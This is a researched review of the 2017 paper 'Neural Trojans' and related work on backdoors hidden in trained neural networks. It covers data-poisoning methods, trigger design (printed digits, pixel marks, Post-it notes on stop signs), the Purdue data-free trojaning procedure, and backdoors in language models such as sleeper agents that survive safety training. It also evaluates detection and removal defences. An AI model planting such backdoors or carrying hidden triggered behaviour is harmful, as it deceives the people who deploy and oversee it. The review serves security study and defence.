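# "Neural Trojans" (2017): hidden malicious functions in neural networks bought from others

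## The setting and the definition: a hidden function in a network bought from a vendor

A neural Trojan is a malicious function hidden in a trained neural network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when it receives a particular input, called the trigger, it produces an output that the attacker chose in advance. Neural Trojans are more commonly called backdoors.

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) considered what a firm can do if it buys a neural network from a dishonest seller and cannot see how the seller trained it. The three, all at the University of Maryland, posted the paper online in October 2017, and it appeared the next month in the proceedings of the IEEE International Conference on Computer Design (IEEE, 2017). The four-page paper was part of a session on hardware security, alongside work on reverse-engineering biochips and on attacks against memory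 caches. Much of its vocabulary comes from hardware security.

### Why anyone would buy a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a fixed function. What the network has learned sits in the weights. To set them, a developer collects examples, each an input x with its correct answer y, and looks for weights that make the error small:

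E(w, T) = (1/2n) Σ ‖f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

Here T is the set of n examples, w is the set of all the weights, and f(w, x) is the network's output for the input x. The training procedure moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers E fastest, and repeats this until the weights barely change. This is supervised training, because every example comes with its answer. If the answers are labels from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the employees of a company, the network is a classifier.

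T is the worrying part of that formula for a buyer, because the trainer chooses the examples in it and the procedure lowers the error on all of them, including any the buyer would not want.

Training a large network in 2017 was slow. Liu and colleagues give the example of ResNet, an image-recognition network that took a few weeks to train on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even with the best graphics processors of the day. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) said this was why developers posted trained networks on public sites for others to reuse or adapt. The commercial trade in trained networks was less developed. Uchida and colleagues thought that shops for them "may appear", on the model of app stores, so a paper about dishonest vendors was partly about a future market. Relying on networks trained by others has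 since become ordinary. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warned in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that organisations become more exposed to Trojans as this reliance grows.

Chip designers use "IP", short for intellectual property, for a ready-made circuit block that one firm sells to another. Liu and colleagues extend the term to neural networks, using "neural IP" for a trained network sold as a ready-made component. A neural IP is "soft" if the buyer can change its weights and "hard" if the buyer cannot, perhaps because the vendor has fixed the weights in circuitry or locked them. One of the paper's three defences is for the buyer to continue training the network, which requires a soft IP.

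The idea for the attack came from watermarking. Uchida and colleagues had trained networks so that the weights carried a string of bits as proof of ownership. To read the bits, the owner multiplies the averaged weights of one layer by a secret matrix and takes each result as 1 or 0 according to its sign. In their best version, a network with a 256-bit watermark got 7.97% of a standard set of test images wrong, compared with 8.04% for a network without one. Liu and colleagues mistakenly describe these watermarks as a set of input-output pairs, when the bits are in the weights and no special input brings them out. The mistake doesn't affect their inference that whoever trains a network can put something extra into it with almost no loss of performance, and that a dishonest trainer could put in something harmful.

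### The hardware Trojan, and how far the likeness goes

Hardware engineers had worried about this kind of supplier for years. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, write that design houses, outside suppliers of IP, makers of design software and factories all help produce a modern chip, and any of them may have a motive to tamper with it. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the circuit. It has a trigger, which is a rare condition, and a payload, which is what the circuit does once that condition occurs. Because the condition is rare, the infected chip passes its normal functional tests.

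Liu and colleagues see two similarities between Trojans in circuits and Trojans in neural networks. In both cases, the component containing the Trojan works correctly on the vast majority of inputs. The Trojan becomes active only in rare conditions, and the component then behaves very differently from a clean one.

"Neural Trojans" also describes two differences from hardware Trojans, both of which leave the buyer of a network worse off than the buyer of a chip. First, a network computes approximately, and its users tolerate occasional errors. If a classifier gets 98 inputs in 100 right, a tester who happens on the trigger and sees a wrong label has little reason to suspect a Trojan. Second, engineers can compare a suspect chip with a trusted "golden" copy, which is why, as Clements and Lao note, an attacker has to keep the physical footprint of a hardware Trojan tiny. The buyer of a neural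 IP has no golden copy, because they bought the network when they lacked the means to build one.

Liu and colleagues let the buyer hold the legitimate training data, so the buyer could in principle train a clean network for comparison. They assume the buyer lacks the capacity to do so, which is fair for a very large network but doubtful for a small one. A clean network would also be a less useful reference than a golden chip. Two honest training runs normally produce different weights, so a mismatch would not prove tampering, and comparing outputs would expose the Trojan only if the buyer happened to feed in the trigger.

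"Neural Trojans" covers only Trojans in the weights. A vendor could also hide one in the network's layout or in extra circuitry, and for those cases the paper refers readers to existing methods for finding hardware Trojans. Clements and Lao later studied hardware Trojans that alter the circuits of individual neurons without changing the weights.

### What counts as a neural Trojan

"Neural Trojans" defines neural Trojans as the "malicious hidden functionalities incorporated in neural IPs by the IP vendor". This definition makes the vendor the attacker. Later usage is broader. For example, the documentation of TrojAI, a US government program on detecting Trojans, includes malicious functions introduced by any route, including tampered training data from the internet and changes to a network in storage or in transit to its user.

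The rest of the definition depends on two kinds of input. Legitimate inputs come from the distribution that the buyer expects, meaning the population of inputs for which the buyer wants the network, with each sort turning up about as often as it does in use. Illegitimate inputs come from a different distribution, which the attacker picks as the source of triggers. In the paper's experiment the legitimate inputs are handwritten digits and the triggers are printed 4s. Writing w* for the weights of the Trojaned network and t for the label that the attacker wants, the aim is:

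- for a legitimate x, f(w*, x) gives the correct label, as a clean network would;
- for a trigger x, f(w*, x) gives t.

Neural Trojans resemble an older attack called poisoning. When Liu and colleagues wrote, "poisoning" mostly meant corrupting an honest developer's training data to make the network worse for everybody. NIST now calls this availability poisoning and notes that it usually shows up in standard accuracy measures, because the damage is general. A neural Trojan barely changes those measures, and the attacker is the trainer, who in ordinary poisoning is the victim. Newer writing can be confusing because NIST also classes backdoors as a form of poisoning, called "backdoor poisoning".

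Adversarial examples, by contrast, do not require a dishonest trainer. The attacker takes a finished network and searches for a small change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. Liu and colleagues cite the well-known photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon with very high confidence after changes that people could not see. Nobody put that weakness there on purpose, whereas an attacker who plants a Trojan chooses the trigger first and then trains the network to respond to it. NIST adds that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control over both the training data, to plant the Trojan, and the inputs at the time of use, to supply the trigger.

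### Why testing should fail

The case against relying on tests goes as follows.

1. The buyer knows only the legitimate distribution, and so has only legitimate test data.
2. On legitimate data, the Trojaned network behaves as a clean one would.
3. The triggers come from another distribution, so the test data contain none.
4. The buyer has no clean copy whose behaviour or construction could give the Trojan away.

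The buyer can therefore see excellent accuracy on the whole test set, and on more data of the same kind, and still learn nothing about whether the network contains a Trojan.

This argument is sound for tests that run the network on legitimate inputs, if its premises are true. The paper's experiments support the premise that the network behaves normally on such inputs. The argument does not cover other kinds of inspection. Liu and colleagues write that the client must rely entirely on functional testing, but this does not follow from their premises, and later researchers searched for the trigger itself or examined the weights directly. The premise most open to doubt is that the buyer has only legitimate data, and the paper's own example gives reason to question it.

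### The spy at the door

A firm building an access control system buys a face recognition network from a vendor. The vendor has trained the network to also recognise a spy as someone with the right to enter, so the system lets the spy in. Liu and colleagues say that the legitimate distribution in this example consists of images of the people who have access, and the illegitimate distribution consists of images of the spy.

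That leaves out nearly everyone, since most people are neither on the staff list nor the spy, and the door is meant to keep them out. A plain classifier cannot do this because it has a label for each employee and none for a stranger, so it matches every face to some employee. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) gives the equivalent result for search systems. If the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, its false positive rate is 100%, because a photograph of a person outside the database still brings up names. A working door system needs a similarity threshold below which it names nobody, and whoever sets that threshold needs strangers' faces to do it.

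This is standard practice in the field. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) distinguishes strangers whose faces were in the training data from strangers whose faces were not, and describes the usual threshold as hard to tune and often unreliable. NIST has included people outside the database in its tests since 2002. For the 2019 report, it set aside 331,254 such people for searches where the correct answer was no match.

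A competent buyer would therefore test the door on strangers, who are not legitimate inputs under the paper's definition. If the definition were changed to count strangers as legitimate inputs whose correct answer is "nobody", it would also include the spy, and the trigger would then come from the legitimate distribution after all.

The spy still gets in. To detect this, a tester would need a photograph of that one person, and even then might not notice anything. One of the strict settings in NIST's report allows one false positive per thousand searches for people outside the database. Over 331,254 searches, that is about 330 wrong matches, and the spy's would be one of them. As Liu and colleagues said, tolerance for occasional errors makes the Trojan harder to detect.

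Experiments with faces support the same conclusion. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) picked a random photograph from the same collection as their training and test images, and planted a backdoor that made the network identify it as a different person. The backdoor worked in all ten runs, even though their system accepted a name only when the network gave it a probability above 0.85. Other photographs did not trigger it. Accuracy on the test images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a clean network.

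Liu, Xie and Srivastava wrote that a trigger from the legitimate distribution would be easy to detect by testing and would lower accuracy. That is plausible if the trigger is a whole class of common inputs, but wrong if it is a single photograph that the tester does not have.

A single photograph is a narrow trigger because it works only for that picture and slightly noisy copies of it, and a real spy's appearance varies from day to day. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) shows how to alter a face-recognition network so that it confuses two chosen people in ordinary, unedited photographs. The altered network classified the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person in 98.47% of comparisons, and in most of the experiments accuracy on everybody else fell by less than 0.05%. The network compares pairs of photographs, so it can handle people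 who weren't in its training data. This is closer to how a real door-entry system works than a classifier with a fixed staff list.

The attacker needs a trigger that the tester is unlikely to have, and one way to get it is to take it from a different distribution. TrojAI's documentation gives a more useful condition: the trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment, and the attacker should either control it or know when it will occur. A spy who chooses when to approach the door meets this condition regardless of which faces count as legitimate. Liu and colleagues also mention rarity when they compare neural Trojans with hardware Trojans, but they base their definition, and two of their three defences, on the difference between distributions. That approach suits the digits in their experiment far better than it suits faces, because a printed 4 is easy to tell from a handwritten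 one.

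## The 2017 experiment, and who described the attack first

The experiment with the printed 4s used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits that researchers often use to test new ideas. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels. Liu and colleagues used a network with 784 inputs (one per pixel), one hidden layer of 300 units, and ten outputs (one per digit). The digit with the highest output is the network's answer. The network has about 238,000 weights, few enough to train on an ordinary laptop.

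### Ten Trojaned networks and a clean one

To plant the Trojan, the team added 864 images of the digit 4 in computer fonts to the 60,000 handwritten training digits and gave them all one label of the attacker's choice. These printed 4s made up about 1.4% of the training set. The training procedure was the usual one, so a printed 4 labeled "7" counted as much as a handwritten 7. The network can learn both the handwritten digits and the attacker's label for printed 4s, presumably because printed 4s look more like one another than like handwriting.

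The team trained ten Trojaned networks, one for each possible label, and one clean network trained without the printed 4s. They tested the networks on 10,000 other handwritten digits and 152 other printed 4s. The Trojan activation rate, the share of printed 4s that got the attacker's label, averaged 99.2%. A typical network missed about one of the 152. On handwritten digits, the Trojaned networks averaged 97.77% accuracy, against 97.97% for the clean one, or about 223 errors in 10,000 instead of 203.

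A buyer would not notice 20 extra errors, and the Trojan may not have caused all of them. Accuracy varies slightly between training runs even without a Trojan, and a single clean network is not enough to measure that variation.

In one of the ten networks, the attacker's label is "4", so the network has learned to read a printed 4 as a 4. That is the right answer, so it is hard to call this a malicious function. Leaving this network out would barely change the average, because even if it scored 100%, the other nine must have averaged about 99.1%. The paper also lacks a control, because Liu and colleagues don't report how the clean network labels printed 4s. The clean network probably reads most of them as 4s, in which case the Trojan caused the wrong labels from the other nine networks.

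The experiment is best read as proof that the attack can work. A dishonest vendor can use an ordinary network and training method, and only has to add fewer than 900 mislabelled images. Any of the ten labels will work, and accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes. The network was small, and there's no obvious reason why a larger one wouldn't also have room for an extra rule.

The experiment provides much less evidence about how far the attack extends. Liu and colleagues tested only one amount of poisoned data, so the results don't show how few printed 4s would have been enough. The 152 test triggers are the same kind of image as the 864 in training, so the 99.2% measures how well the network recognises new examples of a familiar kind of image. MNIST is also an easy dataset, and the paper has no experiment on faces, although a face recognition system is its motivating example.

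Printed 4s would also make a poor trigger in a real attack, because the Trojan stays hidden only if the buyer uses the network only on handwriting. A firm that buys a digit reader for forms or envelopes could easily show it a printed 4, by accident or out of curiosity, and nine of the ten networks would misread it almost every time.

### A mark on the input instead of a separate class

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), at New York University, had posted a related attack, *BadNets*, about six weeks earlier, in August. Their trigger avoids this problem because it is a small mark added to an ordinary input. A handwritten 7 with one bright pixel in the corner is still plainly a 7, but their network classifies it as whatever the attacker wants.

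The victim in BadNets is also slightly different. A user designs a network, deciding on its layers and their sizes, and sends the design and the training data to an outside trainer, such as a cloud service. The trainer sends back the weights. Since the user doesn't fully trust the trainer, they keep back a validation set, which is a batch of labelled examples that the trainer never sees, and accept the network only if

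A(F_Θ′, D_valid) ≥ a*

Here F_Θ′ is the user's design with the trainer's weights Θ′, D_valid is the validation set, A is accuracy, and a* is the lowest accuracy the user will accept. The user might take a* from experience, from a simpler network trained in-house, or from the contract with the trainer. (In a second scenario, the user downloads a finished network and adapts it to a new task.)

The attacker must meet that condition and also make the network misbehave on triggers. Gu and colleagues write the trigger as a function P, with P(x) = 1 if the input x has some secret property and 0 if it doesn't. For every x with P(x) = 1, the network must give the attacker's chosen label, which differs from the one an honestly trained network would give. The attacker may add training examples, change the training settings or even write the weights by hand, but cannot alter the network's design, because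 the user would see the change.

This definition covers the Maryland experiment, since "is a printed 4" can serve as property P. It also excludes the network with the label "4", assuming that a clean network reads printed 4s correctly. A buyer who set a* at 97.9% would have accepted the clean Maryland network and rejected a typical Trojaned one, but only by luck, since they would have had no reason to choose that value.

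For their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues used a convolutional network, a type that slides small patches of weights called filters across the image. Without a backdoor, it classified 99.5% of MNIST images correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. They checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary MNIST image, so none of those images could set off the backdoor. They then copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger and the attacker's labels to the copies, and trained the network on the originals and copies together.

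They used the single-pixel trigger to try every way of turning one digit into another, which made 90 attacks. The worst of them failed on 0.09% of marked images. On unmarked images, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's, and in some cases it was slightly lower. In a harder version, the mark made the network add one to the digit in the image. That attack failed on 0.56% of marked images, while the error on unmarked ones was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the clean network. The adding-one attack matters because the network has to recognize the digit, detect the mark and combine the two, whereas the Maryland Trojan only ever gives one answer.

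Gu and colleagues describe attacks that used more poisoned data than the Maryland one. Marked images made up 10%, 33% or 50% of their training set, and they present success at 10% as the notable result. Comparing this with Maryland's 1.4% isn't fair, though, because a single pixel is a far fainter signal than an entire printed digit.

The researchers say that a backdoored digit reader "is hardly a serious threat", so they moved on to street signs. They trained a network on 8,612 images of US signs to find signs in photographs taken from a car and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were pictures of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, which the researchers pasted digitally onto the signs.

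| Network | Marked stop signs read as speed limits | Accuracy on all unmarked signs | Accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the overall accuracy of all three as comparable to the clean network's, which is fair for the square and the flower. But as the last column shows, accuracy fell in every case on speed-limit signs, the class the attacker wanted stop signs to be mistaken for, and it fell by 12 points with the bomb. A buyer who checked each class separately might have been suspicious. Without a clean network for comparison, however, they could easily have concluded that speed-limit signs were just difficult.

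In another attack, the yellow square made the network give a random wrong answer for any sign. Accuracy on marked signs fell to 1.3%. The clean network got 82.0% of the same marked signs right, so the square itself did little to hide what the sign was. The printed-4 experiment lacks this kind of control.

The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is a small sample, but it shows that the trigger can work as a physical object as well as in a digital image, without any change to the camera or the car's software.

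Gu and colleagues then examined the networks and found that some first-layer filters in the digit networks seemed dedicated to detecting the mark. The sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of units near the end of the convolutional layers became active only when the mark was present. At least some backdoors therefore leave a recognisable trace in the network. However, Gu and colleagues found theirs by comparing marked and unmarked images, which a buyer who doesn't know the mark can't do.

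A filter that looks for unusual inputs can detect the printed 4s much more easily than the marked 7s. A printed 4 differs from handwriting across the whole image, while a marked 7 may differ from an ordinary 7 by only one pixel. Strictly, both come from an "illegitimate" distribution, because no ordinary MNIST image has a bright pixel in that corner. The mark is also more useful to the attacker, who can put it on any stop sign.

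### An older neural Trojan

Geigel (2013), at the Polytechnic University of Puerto Rico, used the phrase "neural Trojan" before either group did, in the abstract of a proof of concept published in the *Journal of Computer Security*. As in the later work, someone trains a network on a compromised dataset, and the network does its intended job until it receives a specific input.

Geigel's network instead carries a malicious program, encoded in its weights alongside what it has learned for its proper task. The trigger input causes the system to interpret data as that program. The attack also requires modified code around the network, since a classifier alone only produces numbers. Geigel built two versions, one with a basic network and one with connections for processing sequences, and tested them with made-up payloads and an existing piece of binary code.

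Geigel's Trojan is close to ordinary malware, but it is hidden in a neural network. Researchers at Purdue University later gave an example of its output: the command "rm -rf /", which tells a Unix computer to delete its files. In the Maryland and New York attacks, the harm comes from the network giving a wrong answer. The software that runs the network can be free of malicious code, so inspecting that software would not reveal the attack.

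### The other Liu

The Purdue description comes from a third 2017 attack, presented in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* by Liu, Ma and colleagues at Purdue and Nanjing University. Its first author, Yingqi Liu, is a different person from Yuntao Liu of Maryland, so "Liu et al., 2017" in a bibliography can mean either paper.

The Purdue attacker downloads a network that someone else has trained and published, alters it and publishes the altered copy. The attacker has none of the original training data. Yingqi Liu and colleagues get around this lack of data in three stages.

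First, the attacker picks a shape for the trigger, such as a small logo, and looks for a unit inside the network that responds strongly to that part of the image. They then adjust the pixels within the shape to make that unit as active as possible. In the paper's illustration, its value rises from 0.1 to 10. Next, the attacker makes substitute training data. For each label, they start from an average of unrelated face photographs and adjust the pixels until the network classifies the image as that person with high confidence. The results mostly don't look like the person, but they serve the same purpose in training. Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers on two versions of each substitute image, one with its proper label and one with the trigger and the attacker's label.

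The team tried this on five networks, for recognising faces, spoken numbers, people's ages and the attitude of a sentence, and for steering a simulated car. On average, the altered networks gave the attacker's output for 96.58% of the original data with the trigger added, and made 2.35% additional test errors. The face network was a published one with 38 layers and about 15 million units, so this is evidence about much larger networks than the Maryland one, which had 300 hidden units.

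Yingqi Liu and colleagues found that an arbitrary logo hardly worked as a trigger, because it affected most units only weakly and the retraining then damaged normal behaviour. The BadNets attacker had the real training data and controlled the whole training, and so could freely choose a flower or a bomb as the trigger. An attacker who arrives after training has to fit the trigger partly to the network.

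### Dates and credit

The order of the three 2017 papers depends on which date counts.

| Work | Deadline for submission | First public version | Formal publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Neural Trojans" (Maryland) | 16 June 2017 | October 2017 | November 2017 |
| BadNets (New York) | – | August 2017 | 2019 |
| "Trojaning Attack" (Purdue) | 11 August 2017 | 2017, as a technical report | February 2018 |

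The Maryland deadline comes from ICCD's *Call for Papers*, and the Purdue deadline from ConfIDent's *NDSS 2018* (2024), an entry in a database of academic conferences. Unless the organisers granted extensions, both groups had submitted their papers before BadNets appeared later in August. Submissions can change before publication, so some ideas in the final texts may have been added later. Even so, the deadlines make it very likely that three groups reached the same kind of attack independently within a few months.

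The citations also support this. None of the Maryland paper's 27 references is to Geigel, BadNets or the Purdue paper. The Purdue paper cites Geigel but not BadNets or the Maryland paper. The Maryland group could have added BadNets, which went online about five weeks before ICCD's 29 September deadline for final versions, but perhaps they hadn't seen it. The Maryland paper lists raising the threat of neural Trojans as its first contribution, but by October others had already raised it.

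The New York group eventually acknowledged the other two groups in the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues. It mentions two papers by "Liu et al." on "backdooring (or 'trojaning') attacks", most likely the Maryland and Purdue ones. (Kang Liu, a new co-author on the journal version, is not the Liu of either paper.) It says these papers study only fully outsourced training, which is roughly right for Maryland but not for Purdue, whose attacker tampers with a network after it has been published.

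Later writers divide the credit differently. In 2020, Yuntao Liu and Srivastava surveyed the field with Mondal and four other Maryland colleagues in *A Survey on Neural Trojans*. They wrote in the abstract that Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that a few malicious training samples could embed a hidden function in a network. This is true, and they don't use the word "first", but it is the only discovery the abstract dates, so a newcomer would naturally take it for the origin of the subject.

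In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US TrojAI program, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call the New York paper, BadNets, "the first work introducing backdoor attacks in image classifiers" and say that the Purdue paper came shortly after. They include "Neural Trojans" in their bibliography but not among the foundational works. They cite the 2019 journal version of BadNets, which came out after both of the other papers, so their order is right only if the August 2017 posting counts.

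BadNets should count from August, when researchers could first read it. It had the more general definition, the more practical trigger and the stronger experiments, so the TrojAI credit is fair for attacks that make an image classifier give wrong answers. Geigel has the better claim to the name and to the broader idea of a network that turns harmful on a chosen input. The Maryland group deserves credit for discovering the attack independently, and was perhaps the first of the three to write it up. It also built three defences and tested them against its own Trojan, while Gu and colleagues discussed possible defences only briefly.

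## The three proposed defences and how each has fared

A buyer who knows what ordinary inputs look like can block strange inputs before they reach the network, train the network further on ordinary ones, or alter every input so that a trigger stops working. Liu and colleagues tried all three defences against the printed-4 Trojan.

### Blocking unusual inputs

Liu and colleagues' input anomaly detection requires the buyer to have labelled legitimate data and be able to place a filter in front of the network. The filter doesn't change the network, so the defence works with a hard IP.

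A filter normally learns from examples of both good and bad inputs, but the buyer has no bad ones. The filter therefore uses ten yes-or-no classifiers, one per digit, each trained to tell its digit from the other nine. It passes an input on to the network if at least one classifier accepts it, and rejects it otherwise. A real handwritten digit must be one of the ten, so some classifier should recognise it.

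The team built two versions of the filter, one using decision trees and the other using support vector machines. A decision tree is a sequence of simple tests, here on individual pixel values, while a support vector machine looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. The team trained each version on 60,000 handwritten digits, then tested it on 10,000 new ones and 1,016 printed 4s. The decision trees rejected 99.8% of the printed 4s, along with 12.2% of the handwritten digits. The support vector machines did worse, rejecting 72.6% of the printed 4s and 13.4% of the handwritten digits.

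A false alarm rate of 12.2% is very high for this task. It means rejecting about 1,220 of the 10,000 test digits, when a typical Trojaned network misreads only about 223. The problem is worse if triggers are rare. If one input in 10,000 is a trigger, the trees will almost certainly catch it, but they will also raise about 1,220 false alarms, so less than 0.1% of alarms will be real. Liu and colleagues recommend the trees where a triggered Trojan would be very damaging and some false alarms are acceptable. One example might be a guarded door where the guard is willing to check one employee in eight by hand.

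The reasoning also has a gap. At least one classifier should accept a handwritten digit, but that doesn't mean all ten will reject everything else. The classifier for 4s has only learned how 4s differ from other handwritten digits, and a printed 4 has a lot in common with a handwritten one. This may be why the support vector machines let through more than a quarter of the printed 4s. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the decision trees did so much better.

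The trees would almost certainly miss the single bright pixel that BadNets used as a trigger. Training picks out the pixels that help to separate the digits, and that pixel is dark in every ordinary MNIST image, so no tree tests it. The trees would therefore treat a 7 the same with or without the mark, and let it through about 88% of the time. A buyer could add a rule against bright corners, but only after thinking of that particular trigger.

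Later filters mostly examine how the network reacts to an input, so they may catch small marks. Reese and colleagues describe several from the TrojAI program. DUBIOUS, from the contractor Peraton, disturbs clean samples in various ways and records how the network's outputs respond. It then rejects any input whose responses fall outside the normal range. SRI International, a research institute, trained a separate network to make the decision by comparing the activity inside the suspect network on a new input with its activity on a set of reference images. Accuracy rose from 0.81 with one reference image to 0.90 with 300. But SRI trained its filter on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known Trojans, and the buyer in "Neural Trojans" has no such collection.

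### Re-training the network

Re-training, now usually called fine-tuning, requires a soft IP, labelled data and enough computing power for a short training run. The buyer starts from the vendor's weights and continues ordinary supervised training on legitimate examples only. None of these examples pairs a printed 4 with the attacker's label, so the buyer hopes the changing weights will overwrite the Trojan.

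Liu and colleagues used up to 12,000 handwritten digits, a fifth of the original training set. The average Trojan activation rate fell from 99.2% to below 10% after about 10,000 digits and to 5.9% after 12,000. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from about 98% to 96%, nearly doubling the number of errors. The clean network's accuracy fell about as much, so a buyer whose network had no Trojan would lose accuracy without any benefit.

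"Neural Trojans" suggests that the smaller sample represented handwriting less well than the full set. The training steps may also have been large, which would damage what the network had learned about both handwriting and the Trojan. The paper doesn't report the step size, so it's hard to tell how much of the forgetting came from the clean data and how much from large steps.

The 5.9% should be compared with the 10% that a clean network would average. A clean network gives each printed 4 exactly one of the ten digits, so if we count how often its answers match each possible attacker's label, the ten rates add up to 100% and average 10%, however it classifies the 4s. The re-trained networks averaged less than that, so they were not behaving just like the clean one. The network whose Trojan label was "4" can have classified at most 59% of the printed 4s as 4s, because a higher rate would have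 pushed the average over the ten networks above 5.9%. Re-training broke the link to the attacker's label, but it didn't reliably teach the networks to recognise a printed 4.

### Why re-training often fails elsewhere

The New York group had already found a backdoor that survived a different kind of retraining. They took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and adapted it to Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might, by retraining only the last three layers from scratch. The new network got 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs right, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network adapted from a clean one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the attacker first multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting units by 20, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, and accuracy on ordinary signs fell by several points.

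That result shows that a buyer can't assume that adapting a network to a new task will remove a trojan. It isn't a direct test of the Maryland defence, which lets all the weights change, because the units that detected the trigger were in layers the user left unchanged. The surviving trojan also lowered accuracy instead of producing a label the attacker chose.

*Fine-Pruning* (Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested fine-tuning directly and suggested why it might fail. In many networks, a unit outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive. If some units output zero on all clean inputs and become active only when the trigger appears, slightly changing their weights does not affect the error on clean data. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and fine-tuning on clean data leaves them and the Trojan in place.

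In their remedy, the defender runs clean inputs through the network, removes the least active units in one late layer until accuracy starts to drop, and then fine-tunes what remains.

| Backdoored network | Attack success with no defence | After fine-tuning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

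Fine-tuning had almost no effect on the backdoor in the traffic-sign network but completely removed the one in the face network. The dormant-unit explanation doesn't easily account for the second result, because Kang Liu and colleagues found clearly visible backdoor units in the face network too. Perhaps changes elsewhere in the network were enough to disconnect those units. Success on one network is poor evidence that a defence will work on another. Liu and colleagues made a similar complaint about the Maryland defences, which had been tested only on MNIST.

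An attacker who expects pruning can force the Trojan into the same units that handle ordinary inputs, so that pruning removes only decoys. But these units also process clean data, so fine-tuning can change them. Pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced this attack's success rate to 0% on faces and speech, and to 36.6% on traffic signs.

Language models have also been difficult to defend. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could persist through standard safety training, as the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts.

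*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) helps clarify when further training works. The researchers planted backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, in six language models. One backdoor made the model switch to French, and another made it write "MY NAME IS BOB". A further 20 training steps on ordinary web text, or about 84 million word fragments, left the backdoors intact. When the researchers then put one of the triggers into 1% of the samples, followed by the normal continuation of the text, the model learned to ignore that trigger and often stopped responding to others as well. The effect on other triggers isn't dependable. In one model with 8 billion parameters, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected it.

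This suggests that a buyer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could plant a harmless backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, in the hope that the attacker's backdoor disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with this procedure on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training the model to ignore it removed almost all the rest. When the researchers had installed several backdoors together, removing a known one also removed 52 of the 60 others.

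In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared several methods on two language models of about 4 billion parameters, with six attacks on each. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the average attack success rate from about 99% to 69% on one model and 65% on the other. The standard deviations were over 40 percentage points, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular attack. Fine-tuning with the known trigger added to ordinary prompts reduced both averages to about 29%.

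Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, involves no training. It compares the model's internal activity with and without the trigger, finds the direction in which the two differ, and edits the weights so that the layers stop producing activity in that direction. Attack success fell to 1.7% and 5.0%, while scores on tests of ability fell by less than 1% on average. However, the defender has to know the trigger already, so Kim and colleagues intend NEEDLE to be used after a separate method has found it.

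TrojAI's teams also produced SEAM, a more drastic version of re-training. The defender trains the network on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its original task and the Trojan, then retrains it on that task with a small set of correct labels. SEAM takes the idea of forgetting in "Neural Trojans" much further and requires no knowledge of the trigger.

### Passing every input through an autoencoder

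The third defence requires the least from the buyer. It needs legitimate inputs but no labels, and it treats the purchased network as a black box, so it works even if the vendor has locked the weights.

The buyer trains an autoencoder, a network that tries to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Its error function is

E(w, T) = (1/2n) Σ ‖f(w, xᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

This is the error function for supervised training, with the input xᵢ in place of the correct answer yᵢ. Because the middle layer is too small to hold every pixel separately, the autoencoder has to learn regularities in its training images. If those images are all handwritten digits, it should reproduce handwriting well and other images badly. The buyer then sends every input through the autoencoder and gives the purchased network only the reconstruction.

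The reconstructed handwriting looked much like the originals, but the printed 4s came out distorted, some so badly that a person couldn't tell which digit they were. The network still gave the attacker's label to only 9.8% of the printed 4s, and Liu and colleagues count the other 90.2% as disabled triggers.

"Neural Trojans" understates the result. As with re-training, a clean network would average exactly 10% on this measure, so 9.8% is about what one would expect if the Trojan had no effect. The paper also reports that the Trojaned networks behind the autoencoder gave the same answer as the clean network behind it on 96.8% of the printed 4s, so the Trojan can have caused at most 3.2% of them to get the attacker's label.

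This defence also lowered accuracy by about two points. The Trojaned networks fell from 97.77% to 95.41% on handwritten digits, which roughly doubled their errors, and the clean network fell from 97.97% to 96.97%. It is unclear why the Trojaned networks lost more, but they may have been slightly more sensitive to distortion.

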